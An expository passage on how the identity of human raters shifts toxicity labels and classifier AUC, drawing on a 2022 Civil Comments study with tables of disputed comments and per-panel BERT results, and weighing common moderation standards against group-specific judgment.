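Suppose people outside an identity group label 100 of 1,000 comments abusive, and a classifier ranks those 100 above the other 900, giving it an AUC of 1 by their labels. Members of the group agree on most comments but consider ten of the 100 to be harmless counter-speech and ten of the 900 to be insults that the outsiders missed. If the order within the 100 and within the 900 is random, the AUC by the members' labels is still about 0.94 across all the comments, but 0 on the 20 disputed ones.

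Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, measured such disagreement on 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, two thirds of them chosen because they mention Black or LGBTQ people. Five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five control raters who were neither judged every comment. Some of the sharpest splits involve counter-speech and insinuation:

| Comment | Perspective score | Control raters who called it toxic | Raters from the group who called it toxic |
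|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the "he did this because he is gay" bigotry | 0.77 | 80% | 0% (LGBTQ) |
| Calls homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour | 0.74 | 0% | 100% (LGBTQ) |
| Accuses Republicans of tolerating insults to Black people but not to white women | 0.50 | 100% | 0% (African American) |
| Remarks pointedly that a killer was Black and the victims white | 0.38 | 0% | 100% (African American) |

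These examples come from the comments with the largest differences, but on average the groups were close. Control raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were 4% lower than LGBTQ raters' and not significantly different from African American raters'. The groups differed most clearly on threats, where control raters' odds were 18% lower than LGBTQ raters' and 29% lower than African American raters'.

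Each group's average rating differed from the control average by at least one point on a four-point scale on about 12% of comments, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. Some of these differences are due to chance. If half of all people would call a comment toxic, then for about one in 500 such comments, all five raters on one panel would call it toxic and all five on another would not. A second control panel would have shown how often raters from the same population differ this much, but the study had only one.

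Goyal and colleagues also trained a BERT model on each panel's labels and measured its AUC on three existing test sets:

| Model | Civil Comments | HateCheck | Template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on control raters' labels | 0.903 | 0.746 | 0.973 |
| Trained on LGBTQ raters' labels | 0.869 | 0.792 | 0.987 |
| Trained on African American raters' labels | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.972 |
| Perspective, for comparison | 0.974 | 0.664 | 0.994 |

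The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had the lowest AUC on Civil Comments and the highest on HateCheck. A developer choosing a model by its Civil Comments AUC would reject this one. The Civil Comments test labels come from a general crowd, so the low AUC could mean that the model is worse or that it learned a different standard from the crowd's. Distinguishing the two would require test labels from LGBTQ raters as well.

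Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes research in which some models consistently labelled too little content as abusive across datasets, while others, including GPT-3.5, consistently labelled too much. A classifier tested on such labels would score higher if it shared the labelling model's bias.

### The case for a common standard

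A site has good reasons not to let each group set the standard for comments about itself. It has to apply its rules to everyone, and users need to know them before they post. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which consistent moderation across users and regions increased trust. Many comments also mention several groups, whose members may disagree with each other. In Goyal's experiment, the model trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control model on harmless sentences with "Muslim" but worse on those with "gay" and "queer".

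Members of the same group can also disagree about labels, as the community members who labelled the slurs for *Policy Over Purpose* sometimes did. Members of a group also sometimes use its slurs to demean each other. Traits unrelated to group membership can affect labels too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* cites a finding that people who tend to put themselves down label more messages harmful. When the average differences between groups are small, a larger and more varied panel might improve the labels more than a separate panel for each group would.

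These arguments support a common rule, but they don't settle who should judge whether a comment breaks it. Control and LGBTQ raters could agree that comments may quote bigotry to condemn it, and still disagree about whether a particular comment does so. In that case, people who know the context are more likely to apply the rule correctly. If the raters disagree about the rule itself, adding more of them won't produce a correct label, and the site has to choose a policy. Reporting the AUC separately against each panel's labels would at least show how much a classifier's result depends on that choice.
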